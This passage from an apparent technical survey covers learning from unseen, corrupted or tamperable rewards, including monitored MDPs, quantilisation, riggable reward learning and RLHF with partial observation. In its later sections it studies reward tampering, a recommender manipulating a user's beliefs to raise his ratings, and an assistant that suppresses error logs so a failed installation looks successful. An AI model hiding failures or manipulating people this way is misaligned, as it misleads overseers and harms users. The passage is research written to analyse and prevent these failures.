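| Observed reward | true reward after a query, otherwise $\bot$ | true reward while on, otherwise $\bot$ |

In the corridor, pushing the button affects what the agent sees many steps later. An agent that already knew what both coins were worth would leave the button alone and walk to the large coin, earning its reward without seeing it.

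The true reward depends on the environment's state and action but not on the monitor's state. A robot that uses this fact can learn how bad a spill is at any time from being told off only while the owner is home. If the designer merged the environment and monitor states into one, the robot would record spills with the owner home separately from spills with the owner out, and it could not use a penalty for one to learn about the other.

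This separation is an assumption about the task and can be wrong. For example, running a noisy vacuum cleaner is worse when the owner is home to hear it. The owner's presence then belongs in the environment's state as well as the monitor's, and scores given while the owner is home are a poor guide to what the robot should do in an empty house.

### Why unseen rewards count

The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

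$$\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\left(r^e_t+r^m_t\right),$$

which uses the true reward $r^e_t$ and not the observed reward. If the goal counted only the rewards that the monitor shows, the robot would do best by seeking attention when it was about to earn praise and avoiding it the rest of the time.

The monitor function $M$ does not appear in this sum, so the optimal policy is the same whether the monitor shows every reward or none. An optimal policy always exists, as Parisi and colleagues point out, but learning it from the monitor's readings is difficult.

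The monitor reward appears in the sum, so it can change which environment actions are best. A penalty for every step under observation gives the robot a reason to finish sooner, even if it does the chore badly. Parisi and colleagues call a problem "invariant" if some policy is optimal both for the full sum and for the environment reward alone. A designer who sets a penalty to discourage needless questions should check that the problem is still invariant.

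### Filling in a missing reading

An agent that receives $\bot$ instead of a reward still has to record something about the action it took. In the example with states A, B and C, asking to see a reward carries no penalty, and an agent that treats $\bot$ as a reward of zero prefers the worst loop. The full comparison also includes a monitor that clips rewards, a common practice in reinforcement learning that replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1.

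| Round trip | True total | Total if unseen rewards count as zero and the agent asks only about gains | Total if the monitor clips and the agent always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | −10 + 2 = −8 | 0 + 2 = 2 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| B–C | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

Clipping makes the two loops look the same, however often the agent asks.

Replacing zero with another fixed number doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent records $v$ whenever it doesn't ask. It can ask about rewards above $v$ and stay silent about rewards below it, so that it records a reward $r$ as the larger of $r$ and $v$. For any $v$ between −2 and 2, the agent prefers the A–B loop. The error disappears only if $v$ is no higher than the lowest possible reward. But then asking always looks better than staying silent, so the agent never stops asking, which is expensive if there is a fee.

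A better method fills the gap with the average of the readings the agent has already seen for the same environment state and action. Once the agent has seen the −10, it records −10 for that move whether or not it asks again.

### Conditions for learning the best policy

Parisi and colleagues prove that this method can learn an optimal policy in any monitored MDP with finitely many states and actions, provided that three conditions hold:

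- The agent can reach every joint state of environment and monitor from every other.
- For every environment state and action, the reward is visible in at least some circumstances, so an agent that keeps exploring will keep seeing it.
- The monitor is truthful, meaning that each reading is either the true reward or $\bot$.

Under these conditions, an agent that never stops exploring keeps observing every reward, so its averages approach the true mean rewards. The problem then reduces to an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve.

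The first condition fails if the robot can permanently break the only camera. Every reward is visible while the camera works, but a robot that learns by trying every action will eventually break it, perhaps before it has seen the rewards it needs. Repairing the camera before each new attempt at the task would restore the condition.

The second fails if one room never has a sensor, because the robot cannot learn by exploring whether it should go there. The third fails in the clipping example, where a reading of −1 could mean a true reward of −1 or −10. Readings that are false in less predictable ways require a separate theory.

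The three conditions are also not enough when rewards are random, because the monitor function may depend on the reward itself. Suppose a chore goes well half the time, for a reward of 1, and badly half the time, for a reward of −5. The owner comments only on the successes. Every comment is true and the robot hears plenty of them, so all three conditions hold. Yet the readings average 1, while the true mean is −2. Counting the silences would not be enough to correct the error, since they would be just as frequent if a failure had a reward of −0.5, which would make the chore worth doing. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore also require the visible readings for each state and action to average to the true mean.

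Parisi and colleagues say their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. For example, a monitor that doubles every reward is untruthful, but doubling leaves the best policy unchanged if there are no monitor rewards.

### Solvable and unsolvable problems

A more exact test asks which problems the agent could be facing, given everything it could ever observe. Two monitored MDPs are indistinguishable if, under every policy, they give the same probability to every finite sequence of states, actions, monitor rewards and readings. Write $[W]$ for the set of problems that the agent cannot distinguish from problem $W$, and $\Pi^*(W)$ for the set of optimal policies in $W$. Parisi and colleagues define $W$ as solvable if

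$$\bigcap_{W'\in[W]}\Pi^*(W')\neq\varnothing,$$

which means that at least one policy is optimal in every problem in the set. If no such policy exists, $W$ is unsolvable. An algorithm gets the same data in all of these problems, so whatever policy it settles on will be suboptimal in at least one of them.

Kazemipour and colleagues restrict the set to problems that differ only in their true rewards and share the same truthful monitor. Without some such restriction, the set would include problems in which every true reward has the opposite sign and the monitor reverses it back, so hardly any problem would be solvable.

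They also use a stricter definition of "solvable", under which $[W]$ must contain only one problem. Suppose that in the two-room house the hall's unseen reward $x$ cannot exceed the kitchen's 3. The robot should then stay in the kitchen whatever $x$ is, so the problem is solvable by the first definition. It is unsolvable by the second because the robot can never find out $x$. The first definition is more useful for judging whether a system needs another sensor, since it does not depend on rewards that could not change the best policy.

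An agent can often still learn something in an unsolvable problem. Parisi and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent never sees the reward of one cell, but sees a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 in every other cell. The hidden reward might be 1 or −1, so no policy is best in both cases. In either case, though, the agent can learn that going to the goal is better than wandering among the zeros. They reserve the word "hopeless" for problems in which the agent can learn nothing about the environment's rewards, as when the monitor always returns $\bot$. The word is broader in partial monitoring, where a game is hopeless if the feedback is insufficient for even one comparison that matters.

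### Assuming the worst about unseen rewards

For unsolvable problems that are not hopeless, Parisi and colleagues propose the minimax-optimal policy, which has the best guaranteed return across all the problems the agent might be facing:

$$\pi_{\text{minimax}}\in\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{W'\in[W]}\ \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\left(r^e_t+r^m_t\right)\ \Big|\ \pi,W'\right].$$

Kazemipour and colleagues reduce this search over infinitely many problems to a single problem. They set every reward that the agent can never see to its lowest possible value, $r_{\min}$, and take the optimal policy of the resulting problem. This works because a policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by visits, and visits cannot be negative, so lowering an unseen reward never raises any policy's return. The resulting problem is therefore the worst case for all policies at once. The argument requires that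 the unseen rewards can all take their lowest values together. If the designer knew that only one of two hidden rooms was dangerous, the worst case would depend on which room the policy visited more.

The agent should be pessimistic only about rewards that it can never see, but it cannot identify these with certainty. A reward that the monitor shows on 5% of visits has about a one in twenty chance of staying hidden for 60 visits in a row. If the monitor shows the reward on only 0.1% of visits, it has the same chance of staying hidden for about 3,000 visits. Learning algorithms for these problems must keep the agent from turning pessimistic too early, because it would then avoid actions whose rewards it still needs to see.

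### The treasure the agent never sees

Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the minimax policy with a choice between three directions. Going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. Under the minimax policy, the agent assumes there is a snake on the left and goes up to the gold, even if the treasure is there.

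Whether this caution is sensible depends on the rewards. It is easy to defend in one of their experiments, where a snake is worth −10, gold 0.1 and treasure 1. Taking the gold loses at most 0.9 compared with the best choice, while going left could lose 10.1. An agent that maximised its expected reward would go left only if it thought the chance of treasure was above about 92%.

Suppose instead that the left path leads to either nothing, worth 0, or a treasure worth 10. The minimax policy still takes the gold. It gives up a possible gain of 9.9 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1, although going left would match the gold on average if the chance of treasure were only 1%. The minimax rule ignores how good the unseen outcome might be. The agent never corrects this mistake because it can't observe anything that would reveal it.

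The policy is also sensitive to $r_{\min}$, which the designer has to supply. If the only way to a goal worth 1 passes through a cell with no readings, the agent will never go to the goal with a lower limit of −10, but will with a limit of −0.1. Setting a very low limit to be safe can therefore produce an agent that does nothing useful.

One way to be less pessimistic is to assume that similar situations have similar rewards, which removes many problems from the indistinguishable set. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, test this with a simulated plant-watering robot that sees rewards in only half of a room. The task is formally unsolvable, because the plants in the other half could have any reward. Even so, a neural network trained on the visible rewards led the robot to water plants properly in both halves. The robot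 also watered cacti placed in the unmonitored half, where the similarity assumption was wrong and watering brought a penalty the robot could not observe.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling also use a graded form of caution. The agent draws $N$ reward models that fit its data and chooses a policy for the average of the $k$ worst. Setting $k=N$ gives ordinary averaging, while $k=1$ with a large $N$ comes close to assuming the worst. In the snake-and-treasure example, the snake is worth −10, the gold 0.1 and the treasure 1. Suppose 95% of the models put treasure on the left and the rest put a snake there. The left path's average value over all the models is 0.45, so the agent takes it. If the agent instead uses only the worst of ten models, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten predicts a snake. This lowers the left path's expected value to about −3.4, so the agent takes the gold.

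## Theory of learning from false reward readings

An agent with a truthful monitor knows which rewards it has not yet seen, but a robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower gets no signal that its reward readings are false. Everitt and colleagues model this situation with the corrupt reward MDP.

### The corrupt reward MDP

Each state $s$ has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1. It also has a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward into the reading that the agent receives:

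$$\hat R(s)=C_s(R(s)).$$

$C_s$ might leave every reward unchanged in the kitchen, while in the shower it turns every reward into 1. The agent sees which state it is in and the reading $\hat R(s)$, but neither $R$ nor $C$. A state is corrupt if its reading can differ from its true reward.

If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every explanation of the readings has an alternative in which the true rewards are reversed. If the robot reads 1 in the shower and 0.2 in the kitchen, both readings may be correct, or the true rewards may be 0 and 0.8, with both sensors reporting one minus the true reward. As with the email filter that gets no feedback, the data are the same in both cases, so the robot behaves the same way.

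This is why no agent can do well in general. Suppose that over $t$ steps in some environment, the best policy earns $M$, the worst earns $m$ and the agent earns $G$. In the mirror image, each reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, so the agent earns $t-G$ and the best policy earns $t-m$. The agent's regret is $M-G$ in the original and $G-m$ in the mirror image. These add up to $M-m$, the most regret any policy could have in either environment, so the agent has at least half the maximum regret in one of them.

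### Why a few corrupt states are enough

One remedy is to assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues simplify the problem further by letting the agent reach every state and stay in any of them. They also assume that for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$, which makes good states plentiful. For example, at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

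Two corrupt states can still make an agent that maximises its observed reward miss almost all of the available true reward. Suppose there are 100 states with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The agent settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. The true rewards of that state and the state with an observed reward of 0.01 could be swapped, in which case the agent never finds out that it is losing 0.99 at every step.

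Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent has the same worst-case regret even if it treats readings only as evidence about the true reward, except under unusual prior beliefs that leave it with no favourite state. Such an agent may decide that a reading of 1 is too good to be true and settle for a state that reads 0.97, but that state could be the corrupt one. The result concerns the worst case, so an agent with accurate beliefs about how its sensors fail could still do well on average.

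### Cross-checking one state's reading from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against a false reading in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the agent can receive a reading for one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask someone how good it is to stand in the shower.

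Suppose a house has three rooms, and a robot in any room can receive a score for any other room. A short circuit garbles every score the robot receives while it is in the shower.

| Where the robot is | Score for the kitchen | Score for the hall | Score for the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Hall | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shower | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Without decoupled feedback, the robot would see only the diagonal of this table (0.8, 0.5 and 1) and would choose the shower. With the whole table, it sees that the kitchen and hall rows agree. If it knows that at most one room is corrupt, it can conclude that both rows are right, since otherwise both rooms would be corrupt. The robot therefore goes to the kitchen. If the house had only a kitchen and a shower, the two rows would disagree and the robot could not tell which was false.

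In general, the agent can work out a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state it knows to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the number of corrupt states, so that correct readings outnumber false ones. With two corrupt states and no state known to be safe, it needs readings from five states. If every state's reward can be observed in one of these two ways, the agent learns all the true rewards in finite expected time and its average regret falls to zero.

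The proof gives only a very weak guarantee about speed because it relies on an agent that moves at random. For 25 states, four actions and journeys averaging up to five steps, the bound is about 330 billion steps.

Whether the condition holds depends on where the feedback comes from. A supervisor can evaluate situations while the robot is back in the laboratory, where engineers have checked its sensors. An agent that learns by watching an expert is less well protected, because each of the expert's actions gives information mainly about nearby states. If the agent misperceives the expert in one state and has no evidence about that state from elsewhere, it may wrongly conclude that the expert wants to stay there.

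Cross-checking also requires that the error depend on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) develops a related method in which the agent asks for approval of one action while taking another. Its guarantee fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the feedback specifically for questions about themselves. An example would be a robot persuading people that persuasion is good.

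### When most of the observers are wrong

A majority vote fails if most observers share a bias. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) considers an agent scored by several evaluators, most of whom may reward flattery or shortcuts. If the average score favours an action whose true reward is lower by $\Delta$, an agent that learns well from that average eventually loses about $\Delta$ at every step.

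Their remedy is to check the evaluators occasionally against a trusted source, such as a safety rule or a known fact. After each check, the agent reduces its trust in each evaluator according to how far that evaluator's score was from the trusted value. If biased evaluators have a larger expected error than truthful ones by some margin $g$, their share of the total trust after $k$ checks is at most

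$$\frac{\text{number of biased evaluators}}{\text{number of truthful evaluators}}\times e^{-\eta g k},$$

where $\eta$ sets how strongly the agent reacts. With four biased evaluators for every truthful one and $\eta g=0.1$, this falls to about 1% after 60 checks.

The method relies on a trusted source, much like a safe state, rather than on an honest majority of evaluators. This helps only if the checks cover the matters on which evaluators are biased. For example, a safety rule won't expose evaluators who reward flattery but report every safety violation correctly. Ghasemi and Crowley's result on evaluators who adapt to the checks also assumes that each check is an unbiased estimate of the true reward, which is much more than a simple rule usually provides.

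### Spotting readings that do not fit

An agent without a second source of reward information can sometimes detect a false reading by comparing it with the readings of similar states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, and that corrupt states violate this limit more than others do. Its algorithm ranks the states by how much they violate the limit, then discards them, worst first, until the remaining readings satisfy it.

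In one of their test grids, neighbouring cells differ in true reward by at most 1, but two corners with a true reward of 6 give a reading of 11. An agent trained on the raw readings went to a corner and earned a true return of 48. An agent using the detection method earned 64, as much as one trained on the true reward, though it needed about 1.8 times as many attempts.

The designer has to supply the measure of distance, and a poor one will mislead the agent. If the true reward changes abruptly, as at the top of a staircase, the agent may discard a correct reading. It will also miss a fault that gradually inflates the readings across a whole region.

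### Quantilisation

An agent that can neither cross-check its readings nor rely on smooth rewards can still limit the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with a reading of at least some threshold $\delta$, and stays there. An adversary who can falsify only $q$ readings can corrupt the best-looking state, but not every state that meets the threshold if there are more than $q$ of them.

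Under the assumptions that defeated the maximising agent, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the states are worth $\delta$ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most $q/((1-\delta)|S|)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, and any other choice gives a true reward of at least $\delta$. The average regret per step is therefore at most

$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

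The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which gives

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

If one state in a hundred is corrupt, the square root is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.9 and the bound is $1-0.9^2=0.19$. The bound allows for ten states above the threshold, one of them corrupt, so the agent has a nine in ten chance of earning at least 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would make a corrupt choice less likely but guarantee an average of only 0.49, because the agent would accept mediocre states. A threshold of 0.98 would guarantee the same average, because there could be as few as two candidates, one of them corrupt.

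The guarantee depends on good states being common. Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and either one or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Most other tiles were worth 0.1, so this condition was not met. A standard learning agent earned about 0.01 per step in both cases. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.05 with one goal tile and 0.77 with four. Results varied widely between runs because each agent commits to one tile and may choose a bad one.

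In most real tasks, an agent cannot get much reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose between policies. Picking randomly among the policies with the highest observed return does not work, because many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues propose a version that chooses between policies supported by separate sets of states, but it needs too much data and computation to be practical. Simulator experiments more often limit optimisation by keeping the agent close to a reference policy.

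### Learning the reward while acting on it

So far, the agent has had no control over what counts as evidence about the true reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes feeding false information to a reward function from changing the function itself, including by influencing the feedback that trains it. An agent that learns its reward function while acting may have a reason to change the function itself.

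*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the first answer it gets. Being a banker yields a reward of 10 if the answer was "banker", and being a doctor yields 1 if the answer was "doctor". If the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother, and so chooses its own reward function while appearing to learn it.

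A learning process assigns a probability $P(R\mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. It is riggable if the agent's policy $\pi$ can change the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R.$$

The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter:

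$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Otherwise it is influenceable. The child's beliefs about its parents determine which properties the process has:

| What the child believes | Riggable | Influenceable |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | no | no |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | no | yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | yes | yes |

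In the middle case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, so the child cannot change the probability of either answer by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, the reward function still depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the world determines it.

Every riggable process is influenceable, but an influenceable process can go wrong even if it is not riggable. In another example, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the rewarded outcome will be a win for white, so the process is not riggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

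Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a larger set of possible environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so the chess agent would reverse its reward under the uninfluenceable one too. An uninfluenceable process ensures that the environment fixes the reward function, but that function may not be the one the designer wanted.

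Riggable processes can also make an agent act against every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right. Asking the father is then better under both reward functions, but the child still asks the mother, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. An agent may also avoid learning. In a grid version where both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money, because not asking left "banker" with a probability of one half.

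Armstrong and colleagues propose making the reward depend on what would have happened under a fixed default policy, such as the answer the mother would have given if the child had gone straight to her. The child can try to predict that answer but cannot change it. The designer must specify the default and what counts as asking, and the agent must be able to estimate what would have happened. Preventing rigging also conflicts with later correction, because a process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable.

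### Relaxing the assumptions

Everitt and colleagues' model assumes that the agent always knows its state and that each state's error stays the same. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) drops both assumptions. At each step, an adversary may replace the reward reading with probability $\varepsilon_R$ and the next-state reading with probability $\varepsilon_S$. It chooses the false values but not when it can insert them, so most readings for every state are correct.

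Their agent gathers readings in batches and limits extreme values before averaging. If 1% of readings are replaced by −1,000,000, an ordinary average falls by about 10,000, while theirs barely moves. With enough data, the remaining error in the agent's estimates of future return is at most of order

$$\max\left(\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_R}}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{\varepsilon_S}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right),$$

leaving out factors for the size and spread of the rewards. The size of the false values does not matter.

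More data cannot remove the error from false rewards. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves this with two one-state problems that produce the same readings but have different true rewards. The remaining error can scale with the square root of the fraction of readings that are false. For example, suppose an action gives a reward of 10 about 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, for a mean of 0.1. An adversary who controls 1% of readings can make a worthless action look identical, so the agent cannot rule out an error of 0.1, which is the square root of 0.01.

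These results don't help the robot in the shower, where every reading is false. The model in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) doesn't help either. It measures corruption by adding up the largest error at each step of each episode, so a permanently faulty shower sensor adds to the total in every episode, even if the robot never goes near the shower.

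Learning despite persistent reward errors requires some trusted information, which need not be a list of safe states. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) start the agent with a set of experiences that contain no reward hacking. When a later reward differs from what the agent predicted, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies using its current estimates and discards the experience if including it gives the lower score.

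If these scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, the agent never accepts an experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could add up. It also assumes accurate scores, which are hardest to obtain in situations unlike the initial experiences.

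All of this work assumes there is a fixed true reward to recover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose preferences change, partly because of the agent. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Ten exposures total 800, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him. Cross-checking would find nothing wrong, because each rating accurately reports what Bob wants at the time.

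Using Bob's initial preferences throughout would prevent this, but would also lock in the views of someone who began as a believer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. The designer still has to choose the baseline, and which one is suitable depends on the person's culture and stage of life.

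## Theory of learning from people who see only part of the outcome

An agent that gets no numerical readings of its reward can instead optimise a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of its behaviour. Developers widely use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models. Even when people see everything the agent does, their choices don't fully determine the true reward. When they see only part of what it does, the reward model can favour behaviour that merely looks good.

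### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The logistic choice rule introduced earlier is known as the Bradley-Terry rule. Given two trajectories, $s$ and $s'$, which are complete records of an episode, a person picks $s$ with probability

$$P(s\succ s')=\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s)-G(s'))\big),$$

where $G$ is the return and $\beta>0$ measures how reliably the person picks the better trajectory.

Take $\beta=1$, and suppose people pick clip A over clip B 73 times in 100. The best-fitting gap in return between A and B is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. If people pick B over clip C 88 times in 100, the gap between B and C is about 2. The model then predicts a gap of about 3 between A and C, so people should pick A over C about 95% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

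A reward model is usually a neural network that has to score clips it has never seen, so it cannot store a separate number for each one. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the person's choice. For A and B, this average is 0.69 if the network predicts no gap, 0.58 if it predicts a gap of 1, and 0.86 if it predicts a gap of 3. Predicting a gap of 3 is worse than predicting none because it gives a low probability to the choices of the 27 people who picked B.

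Large gaps are hard to measure. With a gap of 5, people pick the worse clip only about once in 150 comparisons, so there is about an even chance that a hundred comparisons will contain no disagreement. If there is none, a gap of 50 fits the data at least as well. Experiments with language models also show that a reward model that fits its comparisons can fail on behaviour unlike any in them.

### What remains open when people see everything

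Comparisons reveal only differences in return. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier proof that unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories determine the return function up to an added constant, if $\beta$ is known. The constant does not affect which policy is best.

The rewards of individual steps can still vary. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

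$$R'(s,s')=R(s,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an episode from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the additions cancel except for $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If every episode starts in the same state and ends in a state with zero potential, this remainder is the same for all policies.

For example, the hall could have a potential of 5 and every other room a potential of 0, with no discounting. Entering the hall then adds 5 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 5, so walking in and out adds nothing overall. The best policy stays the same, but someone who inspected the rewards one step at a time might conclude that the designer wanted the robot in the hall.

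Demonstrations leave more uncertainty about the reward. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, and finds that in both fields many reward functions explain the same choices. If someone always stays in the kitchen, the kitchen and hall might be worth 3 and −3, 3 and 2.9, or even 0 and 0. Assuming that people sometimes choose the worse option helps, because how often they do so then gives information about the size of the difference.

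How much this matters depends on what the rewards are used for. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Recommended routes resemble the trips in the data, so the rewards need to be right only about trade-offs like those in the data. Economists had a harder task in Denmark, where they used car owners' past choices to predict the effects of a lower tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied before, so reward functions that fit the past choices equally well could give different predictions.

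### Choosing between rewards that fit equally well

Most methods pick one reward function that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives no indication of how much could be lost if the choice is wrong. They keep the whole set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions that fit, and choose the option $x$ that solves

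$$\min_x\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ L(r,x),$$

where $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when $r$ is the true reward. If $x$ is a policy, the loss can be its regret. The value of this expression measures how uninformative the feedback is for the purpose at hand.

A robot has seen its owner always choose the kitchen over the hall, and every room's reward is known to lie between 0 and 1. In a new house the kitchen is locked, so the robot must choose between the hall and the study. The feedback is consistent with the hall being worth 1 and the study 0, or the reverse, so acting on an arbitrary choice from $\mathcal R$ could lose 1. Flipping a coin between the two rooms limits the expected loss to 0.5, and no rule can guarantee less. If the robot learned from a further comparison that the two rooms' rewards differed by at most 0.2, the limit would fall to 0.1. The original feedback would have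 been enough to choose between the kitchen and the hall.

This rule is less pessimistic than the minimax-optimal policy for monitored MDPs, which always chooses gold worth 0.1 over a path that leads to either nothing or a treasure worth 10. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret takes that path 99% of the time, because its regret from missing the treasure would be 99 times its regret from missing the gold.

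The same approach can produce a reward function instead of a policy, but the best compromise may not itself fit the feedback, just as the centre of a ring is not part of the ring. The guarantee also requires $\mathcal R$ to contain the true reward, which it may not if the person misjudged what they saw.

### Judging by a belief about what happened

Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees observations $o$, such as the lines of a log file, and forms a belief about which trajectory produced them. If $B(s\mid o)$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to trajectory $s$, the expected return after seeing $o$ is

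$$(BG)(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s).$$

The evaluator compares these expected returns using the Bradley-Terry rule. The agent sees the full state.

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees it too, so it credits each judgement to the trajectory that actually occurred. When each trajectory $s$ always produces the same observations $O(s)$, the reward model learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=(BG)(O(s)),$$

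up to a constant. The agent then maximises the expected value of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, instead of the true expected return $J(\pi)$.

The evaluator can err in either direction. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average of $\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G)$ under policy $\pi$, which measures overestimation, and let $E^-(\pi)$ be the average of $\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}})$, which measures underestimation. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

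- Deceptive inflation occurs if $E^+(\pi)>E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator overestimates the policy more, and the policy looks better.
- Overjustification occurs if $E^-(\pi)<E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but the policy is worse.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan what to do next. Deceptive inflation can arise without any intention to deceive, because it only requires training to favour a policy that the evaluator overrates.

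The main theorem concerns two policies. One, $\pi^*$, maximises the true return but not $J_{\text{obs}}$, and the other, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not the true return. If the observations are deterministic, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$. The reason is that

$$E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

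The policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so the right-hand side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. Therefore, either $E^+$ must be larger or $E^-$ must be smaller. In each case, the other condition in the corresponding definition already holds.

The theorem does not estimate how much true return is lost, but it extends to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

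### A failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a software assistant whose evaluator sees only a log. The assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. It can log normally or suppress error messages. A successful CUDA installation appears in the log either way, but if error messages are suppressed, a failed one leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

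The drivers alone are worth 1. A successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11, a visible failure to −4, and a hidden failure to −5, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. Suspicion is the probability the evaluator assigns to the assistant having hidden a failure when the log contains nothing about CUDA. The table gives the expected returns in two cases.

| After installing the drivers | True return, 50% chance of success | Apparent return, suspicion 0.5 | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent return, suspicion 0.9 |
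|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, log normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |

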